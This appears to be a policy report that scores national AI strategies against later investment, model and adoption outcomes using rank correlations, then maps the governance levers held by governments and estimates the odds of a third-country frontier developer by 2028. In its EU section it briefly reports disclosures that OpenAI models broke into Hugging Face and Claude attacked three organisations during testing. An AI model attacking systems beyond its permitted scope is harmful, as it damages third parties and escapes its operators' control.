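Identical orderings give 1 and exactly reversed ones give −1. Take investment in 2013–2024 and investment in 2025. Canada, Germany, India, South Korea and Singapore each moved by one place between the two lists. Israel moved by three, France by four, and the other five countries did not move. The squared differences add up to 5 × 1 + 9 + 16 = 30, so:

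ρ = 1 − (6 × 30) / (12 × 143) ≈ 0.90

Ties need more care. Countries with the same value share the average of the places they occupy. Seven countries have an ambition code of 3 and would fill places 1 to 7, so each gets rank 4. The four countries with a code of 2 get 9.5, and Israel gets 12. The short formula is wrong when there are many ties, so the forecaster calculates the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks instead:

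ρ = Σ(x − 6.5)(y − 6.5) / √(Σ(x − 6.5)² × Σ(y − 6.5)²)

Here x and y are a country's two ranks, and 6.5 is the average rank of twelve countries. For ambition and 2025 investment, this formula gives 39.5 / √(110 × 143) ≈ 0.31, while the short formula would have given 0.39.

Ties also limit how high a predictor can score. Even if the seven governments that claimed world leadership had taken the top seven places for investment, and Israel the last, the ambition code would have scored only 0.88, because it ranks the seven equally.

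The United Kingdom and India share a rank for GDP because their 2019 figures were within a few per cent of each other and later revisions have swapped their order. The table rounds GDP per person to the nearest thousand dollars and treats equal rounded figures as ties.

### What the twelve countries show

The next table gives the rank correlation of each predictor with each outcome. One column repeats the investment test without the two largest countries.

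| Predictor | AI investment 2025 | The same, without the United States and China | Notable models 2025 | Adoption rate, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition code | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Funded commitment | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| GDP | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.45 | −0.74 |
| GDP per person | 0.03 | −0.01 | −0.09 | 0.45 |
| AI investment 2013–2024 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.64 | −0.38 |

Past investment predicts 2025 investment far better than anything else. It would probably do less well with true 2019 figures, but its lead is large. GDP comes second, and the ambition code is well behind. Funded commitment has almost no relation to investment, mainly because the governments of the two countries with the most private investment announced no new public funding in their strategies.

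The ambition code does best on notable models, where its score of 0.56 is higher than GDP's. Leaving this result out would favour structural factors. But six of the twelve countries had no notable model in 2025, so much of the score depends on which countries had any.

GDP per person ranks first only in the adoption column, with a correlation of 0.45. Neither strategy measure exceeds 0.11 there. The income result depends on China and India, the two poorest of the twelve countries and the two with the lowest adoption rates. Among the other ten, the correlation between income and adoption is 0.06, far below the worldwide 0.83 that Misra and colleagues found.

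GDP has a strong negative correlation with adoption in this table, but that does not justify predicting high adoption for small economies in general. The three smallest economies, Singapore, Israel and the Emirates, are all rich and were included because they matter in AI. The correlation would look very different in a sample that included small, poor countries.

Generative AI adoption has no persistence baseline from 2019 because almost nobody used the technology then. A later baseline is hard to beat, since the twelve countries' ranking in the first half of 2025 has a correlation of 0.97 with their ranking in early 2026.

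Neither method would have predicted the cause of the few changes in that order. South Korea overtook Germany and the United States. Microsoft links South Korea's rise to ChatGPT use, which surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, a model much better in Korean than earlier ones. Japan climbed from 56th to 48th globally between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, and Microsoft gives better Japanese-language models as one reason. A forecaster in 2019 could have recorded each country's main language, but would have had to guess how fast American companies' models would improve in it.

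The adoption ranking also changes over time. According to RYT9, South Korea had reached 12th place worldwide by the second quarter of 2026, which almost certainly put it ahead of Israel and Canada. That change alone would raise the ambition code's correlation with adoption from 0.04 to about 0.15.

### Chance, two giants and single companies

If two rankings of twelve countries were unrelated, their correlation would still be above 0.59 or below −0.59 about one time in twenty by chance. Only three of the results for all twelve countries are that strong: past investment against 2025 investment, past investment against notable models, and GDP against adoption, which has the opposite sign from what most forecasters would have expected. The three main columns contain fifteen correlations, so chance alone would produce nearly one that strong on average.

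GDP's score of 0.58 for investment falls just short. Ranking the United Kingdom above India in 2019 raises it to 0.59, and ranking India above the United Kingdom lowers it to 0.57. A result that depends on a revision to British or Indian statistics is not strong evidence either way. The choice of outcome measure matters more. Stanford HAI also counts newly funded AI companies, and a few very large deals affect that count less than they affect total investment. GDP scores 0.71 on that count, compared with 0.85 for the matching baseline and 0.36 for the ambition code.

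Using ranks also keeps the United States and China from dominating the result. When GDP and 2025 investment are measured in dollars rather than ranks, their correlation is 0.83, but it falls to about 0.2 without those two countries. The higher figure mostly reflects the two largest economies attracting the most money, a pattern already well known in 2019.

One company can have a similar effect on a smaller country. France rose from eighth place in the baseline to fourth in 2025, the largest move in the table. In September 2025, the French developer Mistral AI raised €1.7 billion (about $2 billion) in a single funding round. Stanford HAI's total should include that round. If it does, France would have had about $2.4 billion without it and stayed in eighth place, and the ambition code's correlation with investment would have been 0.16 instead of 0.31.

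Counts of notable models are even more sensitive to small changes, as LG's share of South Korea's total suggests. If an Israeli company had released one notable model, Israel would have tied with Britain, France and Canada, and the ambition code's figure would have dropped from 0.56 to 0.37.

A single coding decision matters just as much. The American executive order of February 2019 is coded 3 here, as a strategy. Under Dutton's stricter definition, a coder could reasonably give the United States a 0, which would change the ambition code's correlation with investment to −0.05. No reasonable change to the baseline figures has as large an effect, because the baseline does not require anyone to interpret a document.

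### Forecasts published at the time

Predictors chosen in 2026 may reflect hindsight. Assessments from 2017–2020 avoid this problem because their indicators were chosen before the outcomes were known. Few of these assessments were explicit forecasts, so anyone scoring them has to judge what a reader would have concluded from them.

| Published | What a reader would have expected | What happened | Score |
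|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Insights, December 2017 | The United Kingdom ahead of the United States | United States far ahead on models and investment, behind on adoption | Wrong for industry, right for use |
| Ding, March 2018 | American capability about twice China's | 1.7 times for models, 23 times for private investment | Right order, mixed on the gap |
| Center for Data Innovation, 2019 | United States first, China second and closing, EU third | That order for models; China behind Europe on private investment | Mostly right for models |
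| CSET, 2020 | A possible bubble in Chinese AI start-ups | Chinese private investment far behind American | Plausible, cause unclear |
| Belfer Center, 2020 | China possibly ahead in applying AI by about 2030 | Depends on the measure | Open |

Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, ranked the 35 countries that then belonged to the OECD by how ready their governments were to use AI in public services, and put the United Kingdom first. The index left out China, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, four of the twelve countries compared here. The 2019 edition covered nearly every country and ranked Singapore first and China 20th. Singapore's rank was a good forecast of its public use of AI, but China's was a poor forecast of its ability to build leading models. The index measured governments' readiness to use AI, not their countries' capacity to develop it, and Oxford Insights did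 not claim otherwise.

Jeffrey Ding's index in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) is a better test of structural forecasting. It combines each country's estimated share of the world total for four drivers of AI (hardware, data, research and algorithms, and commercial activity) into a score out of 100. The United States scored 33 and China 17. China led only on data, which would have had to count more than four times as much as each of the other drivers for the two scores to be equal.

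Ding's ratio of 33 to 17, or about 1.9, is close to the 2025 ratio for notable models, of which the United States had 1.7 times as many as China. By Epoch AI's estimate, however, the United States has received about seven times as much of the AI compute added since 2022 as China has, and its start-ups raised 23 times as much private money in 2025. The investment figure exaggerates the gap because it leaves out Chinese state funds, but that omission does not explain the gap in chips.

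The index also gave the rest of the world much more weight than it turned out to have. The scores for the United States and China add up to 50, which leaves half of the world's capability to everyone else. In 2025 the two countries accounted for 80 of the 89 notable models that Stanford HAI lists by country, and for 87% of private AI investment. Ding called the index a first estimate and said its relative sizes mattered more than its exact numbers. It also measured potential in 2018, not position in 2025. A reader could still have used it to reject the claim, common in 2018, that China was winning. That was its most useful prediction, although a persistence forecast would also have put the United States first.

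In 2019 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank in Washington, compared China, the EU and the United States on similar indicators. It ranked the United States first, China second but quickly closing the gap, and the EU third, though it judged China to be behind both in high-quality talent. The overall order held for notable models, of which Europe had two in 2025, but not for private investment, where Europe, including the United Kingdom, attracted $20.9 billion and China $12.4 billion.

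The think tank's data also show that Chinese AI start-ups raised more than American ones in 2017, but not in 2016 or 2018. A persistence forecast based on 2017 alone would have put China first and been badly wrong. A baseline should therefore average several years, particularly for investment, which a few deals can swing.

CSET's *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* noted that the high valuations of China's AI start-ups could be a sign of a bubble, and that billions in state money might distort the market. Chinese private investment did lose ground, rising 32% in 2025 while the American total rose 160%. But the Chinese government's campaign against its large technology companies and American export controls also discouraged investors after 2020, so the low Chinese total does not confirm that the start-ups were overvalued.

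An essay from Harvard's Belfer Center warned of a prospect that China would overtake the United States in applying AI within a decade. The deadline is about 2030, and the evidence so far points in three directions:

- People: 16.4% of working-age people in China use AI tools, against 31.3% in the United States. China's figure is one of the least reliable in the data, since Misra and colleagues had only limited usage records from there.
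- Companies: in a McKinsey survey that Stanford HAI reports, 88% of respondents in Greater China said their organisations used AI in 2025, against 90% in North America. China's share had risen 13 points in a year.
- Factories: China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

The essay did not fix a measure of "applying AI", so in 2030 its defenders and critics will be able to choose different ones.

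These assessments ranked the leading countries reasonably well but estimated the gaps between them badly. None of the indicators predicted a 23-fold gap in private investment, because the generative AI boom that produced it had not begun.

### Objections to the comparison

Hindsight is unlikely to explain the choice of GDP and past investment, since an economist in 2019 would have looked them up first. It may explain the choice of electricity, which many analysts now treat as essential but which was not among Ding's four drivers. Ding also gave data and hardware equal weight, which raised China's score, and a list made today would probably not weight them equally. A structural model that combined GDP, electricity and chip supply with weights chosen in 2026 might score much higher than GDP's 0.58, but nobody could tell how much of the improvement came from knowing the outcomes.

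Reporting only the best structural predictor for each outcome would also rely on hindsight. That predictor is GDP for investment and GDP per person for adoption, and each has a correlation with the other outcome that is close to zero or has the wrong sign. Someone who had chosen one of them in 2019 and used it for both outcomes would have done well on one and failed on the other.

The choice of countries has the same weakness, because all twelve are prominent in AI today. Saudi Arabia is not among them, but its government claimed a place among the leading nations, and its start-ups raised $2.03 billion in 2025 after very little in earlier years. Adding it lowers the persistence baseline's correlation with investment from 0.90 to 0.86, because the baseline would have ranked it last. The ambition code's correlation also falls, from 0.31 to 0.25. Saudi Arabia's strategy predicted the direction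 correctly and the baseline did not, but one case does not outweigh the others.

**Strategies as statements of intent.** Many officials would say that their strategies set a direction and were never meant as forecasts. This is a fair defence of the officials, but it does not justify using their strategies to make predictions. If a strategy states what a government intends, it can be tested differently, since the money it pledged should at least predict what the government later spent.

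Three European countries allow a limited comparison of AI funding pledges with public AI contracts. Relative to GDP, Germany pledged the most, followed by France and then the United Kingdom. Stanford HAI estimates that public AI contracts from 2013 to 2024 totaled $1.6 billion in the United Kingdom, $505 million in Germany and $320 million in France, so the United Kingdom had by far the largest total despite the smallest pledge. The comparison is imperfect because German and French strategies relied heavily on research grants and university posts, which contract totals exclude, and some of the contracts came before the strategies. A proper test would use each government's audited AI spending after 2020, which only a few countries publish in usable form.

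A government might use its strategy to build the talent, infrastructure or habits that later look like structural advantages, as Taiwan did by supporting TSMC. If strategies from 2017–2020 had done the same, countries with bolder strategies should have risen above their baseline positions.

Countries with more ambitious strategies rose only slightly more than the others. Between the 2013–2024 ranking and the 2025 one, the seven countries with a code of 3 rose by an average of 0.29 places and the four with a code of 2 by 0.25. Israel, with a code of 0, fell three places. The whole gain among the seven came from France. Without Mistral's funding round, they would have lost 0.14 places on average, while the four countries with a code of 2 would have gained 0.75. The baseline includes several years after the strategies, so the test would understate the effect of a strategy that worked quickly.

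The argument is stronger for adoption. Microsoft observes that the leading countries, including the Emirates, Singapore, Norway, Ireland, France and Spain, invested early in digital infrastructure, AI skills and government use. Middle East AI News' *UAE extends global lead in AI adoption* makes the same case for the Emirates, citing an AI summer camp that has run for seven years. It reports that about 67% of people there trust AI, compared with 32% in the United States, and credits early programmes for this. Trust may well have helped adoption, but without a survey from before 2017 it is impossible to say how much of that trust came from the programmes, because people there may already have been keen on new technology.

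Ireland's high adoption rate is hard to credit to a national AI strategy. The rate, 48.4%, is the fourth highest in the world, but the government did not publish its first strategy until July 2021, so Ireland's ambition code in this comparison would be 0. Early investment in broadband and digital skills could still explain the result. A forecaster in 2020 would have found evidence of that investment in budgets and internet statistics, because Ireland had no AI strategy yet.

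## Forecasting which states will matter for governing frontier AI

A government can shape frontier AI even if its country builds no frontier models. The EU's 27 member states together had one notable model in 2025, yet the European Commission can now fine any developer that sells frontier models in Europe. Forecasts of which states will govern frontier AI therefore need to consider more than where the models will be built.

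### Five levers

A state matters for frontier AI governance if developers would act differently because of what its government decides. A government can get that influence in five ways:

- **Legal authority over developers:** it can give orders to the companies that build frontier models and punish them for refusing.
- **Authority over hosted compute:** it controls the land, permits and power of the data centres where models train and run.
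- **Control of a chokepoint:** it can license or block a part of the supply chain that others cannot soon replace.
- **A market that developers will not leave:** it can attach conditions to sales because the sales are worth more than the conditions cost.
- **Skill in testing and convening:** its experts can find out what a model does, and other governments come when it calls a meeting.

| Lever | Best predictor | Main holders in late 2026 | Recent use |
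|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Location of developers; laws and dated bills | United States, China, EU | EU demands for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, October 2026 |
| Hosted compute | Capital and time to power | United States, China | Malaysian permits for re-exporting American AI chips, July 2025 |
| Chokepoint | Companies' existing market shares | United States, Taiwan, Netherlands, South Korea, Japan | US chip licensing, November 2026 |
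| Market | GDP | United States, EU | Most leading developers' signatures on the EU's code of practice |
| Testing and convening | A named office with a budget | United Kingdom, United States | UK tests of American models before release |

### Law and testing are built by decision

A state can pass a law or found a testing institute without first building power stations or training a generation of engineers. Governments' stated plans should therefore predict laws and testing institutes better than they predict who builds models.

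The EU is the best example, because its 2018 plan was a poor guide to European investment but started the work that led to the AI Act. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, seven years and eight months after the plan. The Commission says it can request information, ask for access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. Developers must also notify it when they know they are building one of the most advanced models. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that the powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters, and that the Commission can fine a company for refusing an information request. The risks in scope include loss of control and cyber attacks (Fortune, 2026).

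The Commission is already using the new powers. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face during testing, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or January.

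The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. The Commission could treat them as failures to assess risk, but *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. The Commission's AI Office also has too few people and too little money for the work ahead, according to a finding by the policy group Pour Demain cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The group recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

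China's legislative plans are only a partial guide to what it will enact. The State Council's 2017 strategy aimed for an initial system of AI laws and safety assessment by 2025, and China has partly met that target. Developers have had to register public chatbots with the internet regulator since 2023, but there is still no single AI law. The State Council listed a draft law in its 2023 and 2024 work plans but did not publish one. In November 2026 an official of the state planning agency promised to speed up a comprehensive law and to set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese business publication Caixin. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that the same official said China would strengthen AI regulation during 2026–2030. He gave no date for the law, and two earlier plans slipped, so forecasters can have some confidence in a law by 2030 but much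 less in one by the end of 2027. China's government already has great power over its developers, so a law would mainly change how it uses that power.

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes a mix of executive orders, existing agency powers and state laws. Executive policy can reverse quickly. President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety in January 2025 and repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements. Yet according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), his new AI task force announced on 9 October 2026 that developers must report security incidents. A forecast based on the January 2025 orders would have missed this requirement.

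American officials can also influence AI companies without a statute, because the companies are on their territory. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until US officials had checked them. The stated reason was "because they're American companies" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic then held back a model from its Mythos line.

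Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023, is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, although Britain had only one notable model in 2025. Forecasters could not have predicted the institute's role from Britain's GDP, its number of models or its 2018 sector deal, which contained no plan to test frontier models. A useful forecast became possible only later, when the government named an office and gave it a budget.

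The institute depends on developers' cooperation, and therefore on Washington's. The White House dropped its request in October, after Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, lobbied for the change. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan was "very confident" of access but said a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain's testers have no legal right of access to models. The Commission does have that right, but too few staff.

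### Compute, chokepoints and markets follow structure

Host governments have less power over compute than the number of chips in their territory suggests. Malaysia used its authority as a host in July 2025, when it began requiring permits for re-exporting American AI chips. Sixteen months later the United States put Malaysia on a list of five countries whose buyers need American licences, citing the risk of diversion, as Morrison Foerster notes. The supplier's rules therefore limit what the host can offer. Liu and Turobov argue more generally that neither a company's headquarters nor a factory's location is enough to establish government control.

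Europe 2031 projects that the US share of AI compute, measured in gigawatts, will fall slightly below 70% by 2031. China will have about 15%, other countries outside Europe 11%, and Europe 5%, after a brief rise to 8% in 2028. On those figures, no country other than the United States and China will host a large enough share for its government alone to delay frontier development.

The holders of chokepoints change slowly, since most of these industries took decades to build. The American chip rule of November 2026 extends to data centres in third countries. Other governments have chokepoints too. The Dutch government has required licences for some of ASML's chipmaking machines since 2023. In October 2025 China's government announced broad export limits on rare earths, which chipmakers need, and suspended them within weeks as part of a truce with Washington. But Epoch AI estimates that China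 is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

A market gives a government leverage only if developers would rather obey its rules than leave. Suppose a country copies the EU's maximum fine, written f, of 3% of worldwide sales. Let p be the chance of receiving that fine in a given year and m the profit margin on sales. A developer stays if the country's share of its worldwide sales, s, satisfies:

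s > (p × f) / m

With a 10% chance of the maximum fine, 3% of worldwide sales, and a 30% margin, a developer would stay in a country only if it provided more than (0.10 × 0.03) / 0.30 = 1% of the developer's worldwide sales. Developers would stay in Sudria, the larger hypothetical country, which might account for 4% of sales, but would leave Norland, which accounts for perhaps 0.1%. The cost of following the rules raises the threshold further. Because market size affects whether developers stay, total GDP is the best predictor here, and small countries gain by sharing a rulebook.

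Most of the relevant developers have signed the EU's code of practice on general-purpose models, according to the European Commission. That fits the formula, although a voluntary code is less demanding than an order to withdraw a model. China's large market gives its government little leverage over OpenAI or Anthropic because neither offers its services there.

### Ten governments to watch

An official who can follow ten governments closely could start from the levers:

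- The United States holds all five.
- China has legal authority over its developers, the second-largest stock of compute and a chokepoint in minerals.
- The European Commission has a law with penalties and a market that developers want to keep.
- The United Kingdom has the strongest testers outside the United States.
- Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan each hold a chokepoint. South Korea also has a comprehensive AI law.
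- The United Arab Emirates may host a large share of future compute.
- India has a huge potential market and, by Europe 2031's count, 5 gigawatts of announced large data centre projects.

Nine governments in the country comparisons have an ambition code of 3, but only five of them are on this list. A list drawn from ambition codes would add the other four (France, Germany, Russia and Saudi Arabia), and there would be no reason to prefer Taiwan or the Netherlands. France and Germany still matter, but mostly through their votes and influence in the EU.

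India, in tenth place, is the weakest choice because it has no frontier developer and no chokepoint. Someone who cares more about testing could reasonably replace it with Singapore, whose government issued a framework for AI agents in January 2026.

### The debate over middle powers

Some analysts would list only the United States and China. In 2017 the investor Kai-Fu Lee predicted that most countries would become economically dependent on whichever of the two supplied their AI software. Much of what has happened since fits his prediction, including the two countries' large shares of notable models and AI compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than one site Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana.

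On this view, smaller states can use their leverage only while Washington allows it. Britain lost early access to some models because of one White House request. The Netherlands restricted ASML's exports after American pressure, and ASML's machines contain American parts. A government in that position would find it very hard to use its chokepoint against the United States.

The opposing case starts from the fact that neither power can build frontier AI alone. American chip designers need Taiwanese factories, Dutch machines, Korean memory and Japanese materials. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that no single democracy, including the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. They propose a coalition that would approve allied investments faster, conduct joint research on safety and security, and set common standards for reporting incidents. Europe 2031 argues more defensively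 that foreign governments will hesitate to cut off a continent that already hosts a meaningful share of the world's compute.

The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) predicts that most countries will use AI policy defensively, to manage their dependence on others, because only those with surplus capital or technical capability can spread their own models and rules abroad. It advises governments to choose which layers of the supply chain to build and which to get from partners.

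The two sides disagree mainly about American cooperation. The Carnegie coalition includes the United States, so its strength is weak evidence of what the other members could do if Washington objected. The British case does not settle the matter either, because ministers regained access within weeks but needed American consent to do so.

The EU's dispute with OpenAI and Anthropic is a better test, because the Commission does not need Washington's permission. If the two companies change how they contain models during research in California, a middle power will have directly changed how frontier AI is developed. If they win the dispute over the research exemption, or release models later in Europe to avoid the rules, Lee's followers will have a stronger argument.

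The evidence so far suggests that middle powers can inspect models, delay sales and make themselves harder to ignore. No single middle power has shown that it can decide whether an American or Chinese company trains a model.

### Will a third country have a frontier developer by the end of 2028?

The debate would change if another country had a frontier developer of its own, since its government would gain direct legal authority over one. The question needs exact terms before anyone gives it a probability:

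- The developer has its headquarters outside the United States and China, including Hong Kong, and no American or Chinese parent. Google DeepMind therefore does not count.
- It trains the model from scratch and releases it to the public by 31 December 2028. An adapted version of someone else's model does not count.
- On the day of release, the model scores at least as high on a broad capability index, chosen in advance, as the best publicly released model of four months earlier.

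Prabhakar and colleagues put leading Chinese models three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones in mid-2026, so even the best Chinese developers would meet the last condition only some of the time.

**The persistence baseline.** No developer outside the two countries clearly met these terms in the six years from 2021 to 2026. The closest was probably France's Mistral AI, whose Large 2 model of July 2024 came near the American models of that spring on several benchmarks. Pure persistence gives a probability of zero, which is too confident after only six years. The rule of succession, a standard correction, acts as if the forecaster had also seen one success and one failure. After n years without a success, the chance of at least one in the next two years is:

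1 − (n + 1) / (n + 3) = 1 − 7 / 9 ≈ 22%

Counting Mistral's model, a borderline case, as a success would nearly double the baseline to 42%. But both figures hold only if entry is as easy as it was in 2021–2026, and it is now much harder.

**Capital and chips.** To follow the frontier as China's leading developers do, a newcomer would need roughly 1% of the world's AI compute. Europe 2031 estimates that China has about 5% of the total, measured in H100-equivalents. Split evenly among the six leading Chinese AI companies that Epoch AI tracks, that would be less than 1% each.

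World capacity was about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 and is growing about 2.2-fold a year, which implies 66 gigawatts at the start of 2027. One per cent of that, 660 megawatts, would cost $23–40 billion to build at industry estimates of $35–60 billion a gigawatt, and a one per cent share would cost more by 2028. Mistral's largest funding round in 2025 was about $2 billion, and Japan's government has offered its national model project about $6 billion over five years. Renting chips would only spread the cost.

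The next table gives the chance that a developer in each group gets 1% of the world's compute by mid-2028. All the figures are judgements, which readers can replace with their own.

| Developers | Chance of the money | Chance of the chips, given the money | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 15% | 95% | 14% |
| Japan and South Korea | 10% | 95% | 10% |
| Emirates and Saudi Arabia | 30% | 40% | 12% |
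| All others | 5% | 100% | 5% |

The Gulf states have the money but need American licences, and their governments may prefer to rent their data centres to American companies. The main obstacle for France, Japan and South Korea is money. If the four rows are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 35%.

Compute is not enough, since Chinese developers also draw on a far larger pool of researchers. Suppose a developer with the compute has a 15% chance of matching the frontier within four months, and a 90% chance of releasing the model in time. A developer without the compute might still succeed through a much cheaper training method, with a chance of perhaps 2%. The structural estimate is then:

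0.35 × 0.15 × 0.90 + 0.65 × 0.02 ≈ 6%

The past record deserves some weight, but less than the structural estimate, because most of it comes from a time when training was cheaper. Giving it a quarter of the weight produces:

0.25 × 22% + 0.75 × 6% ≈ 10%

A looser test would allow a lag of eight months. If that raises the chance of matching the frontier from 15% to 50% with the compute and from 2% to 6% without it, and if Mistral's 2024 model counts as a success, the same method gives about 25%.

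If one of these developers were certain to secure the compute, the 10% estimate would rise only to about 16%, because matching the frontier is the harder step. A narrower gap between leaders and followers would also raise the estimate. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. If that trend continued and raised the chance of matching the frontier to 40%, the estimate would also be about 16%. Both changes together would bring it to about 33%.

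Three other events would call for a new estimate:

- A leading Chinese or American developer moves its headquarters to a third country, such as Singapore. This could produce a yes without any new compute.
- American companies keep their best models for internal use. The public frontier would then move more slowly, and a follower could match it while remaining far behind the real one.
- An American company buys Mistral, or Mistral turns to services as Germany's Aleph Alpha did. The French row would then fall to almost nothing.

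Unless one of these happens, officials can plan on frontier AI developers being American or Chinese through 2028. Other governments will have to rely on markets, chokepoints and testing to influence them.

### A checklist for reading a new strategy

1. **Lever.** Which of the five levers would the plan strengthen? A plan for training courses may be good policy without adding to any of them.
2. **Instrument.** Is there a law, a budget line or a named office, or only a goal? Read the related laws and budgets too. Prabhakar and colleagues assess a government's whole set of official documents because the best-known one can hide both strengths and gaps.
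3. **Date.** Does each promise have a deadline, and has the government let an earlier one slip?
4. **Money.** How much is new public money per year? For a frontier model, compare it with the cost of 1% of the world's compute.
5. **Permission.** Whose consent does the plan need? It may depend on chip licences from Washington or on model access that a developer can withdraw.
6. **Control.** Does the government have authority over the company, the site or neither?
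7. **Omissions.** Which of the country's suppliers does the plan leave out? They may matter more than anything in it.
8. **Baseline.** What would you have forecast for this country the day before publication? Change that forecast only for a specific measure, and write down when and how you will check it.
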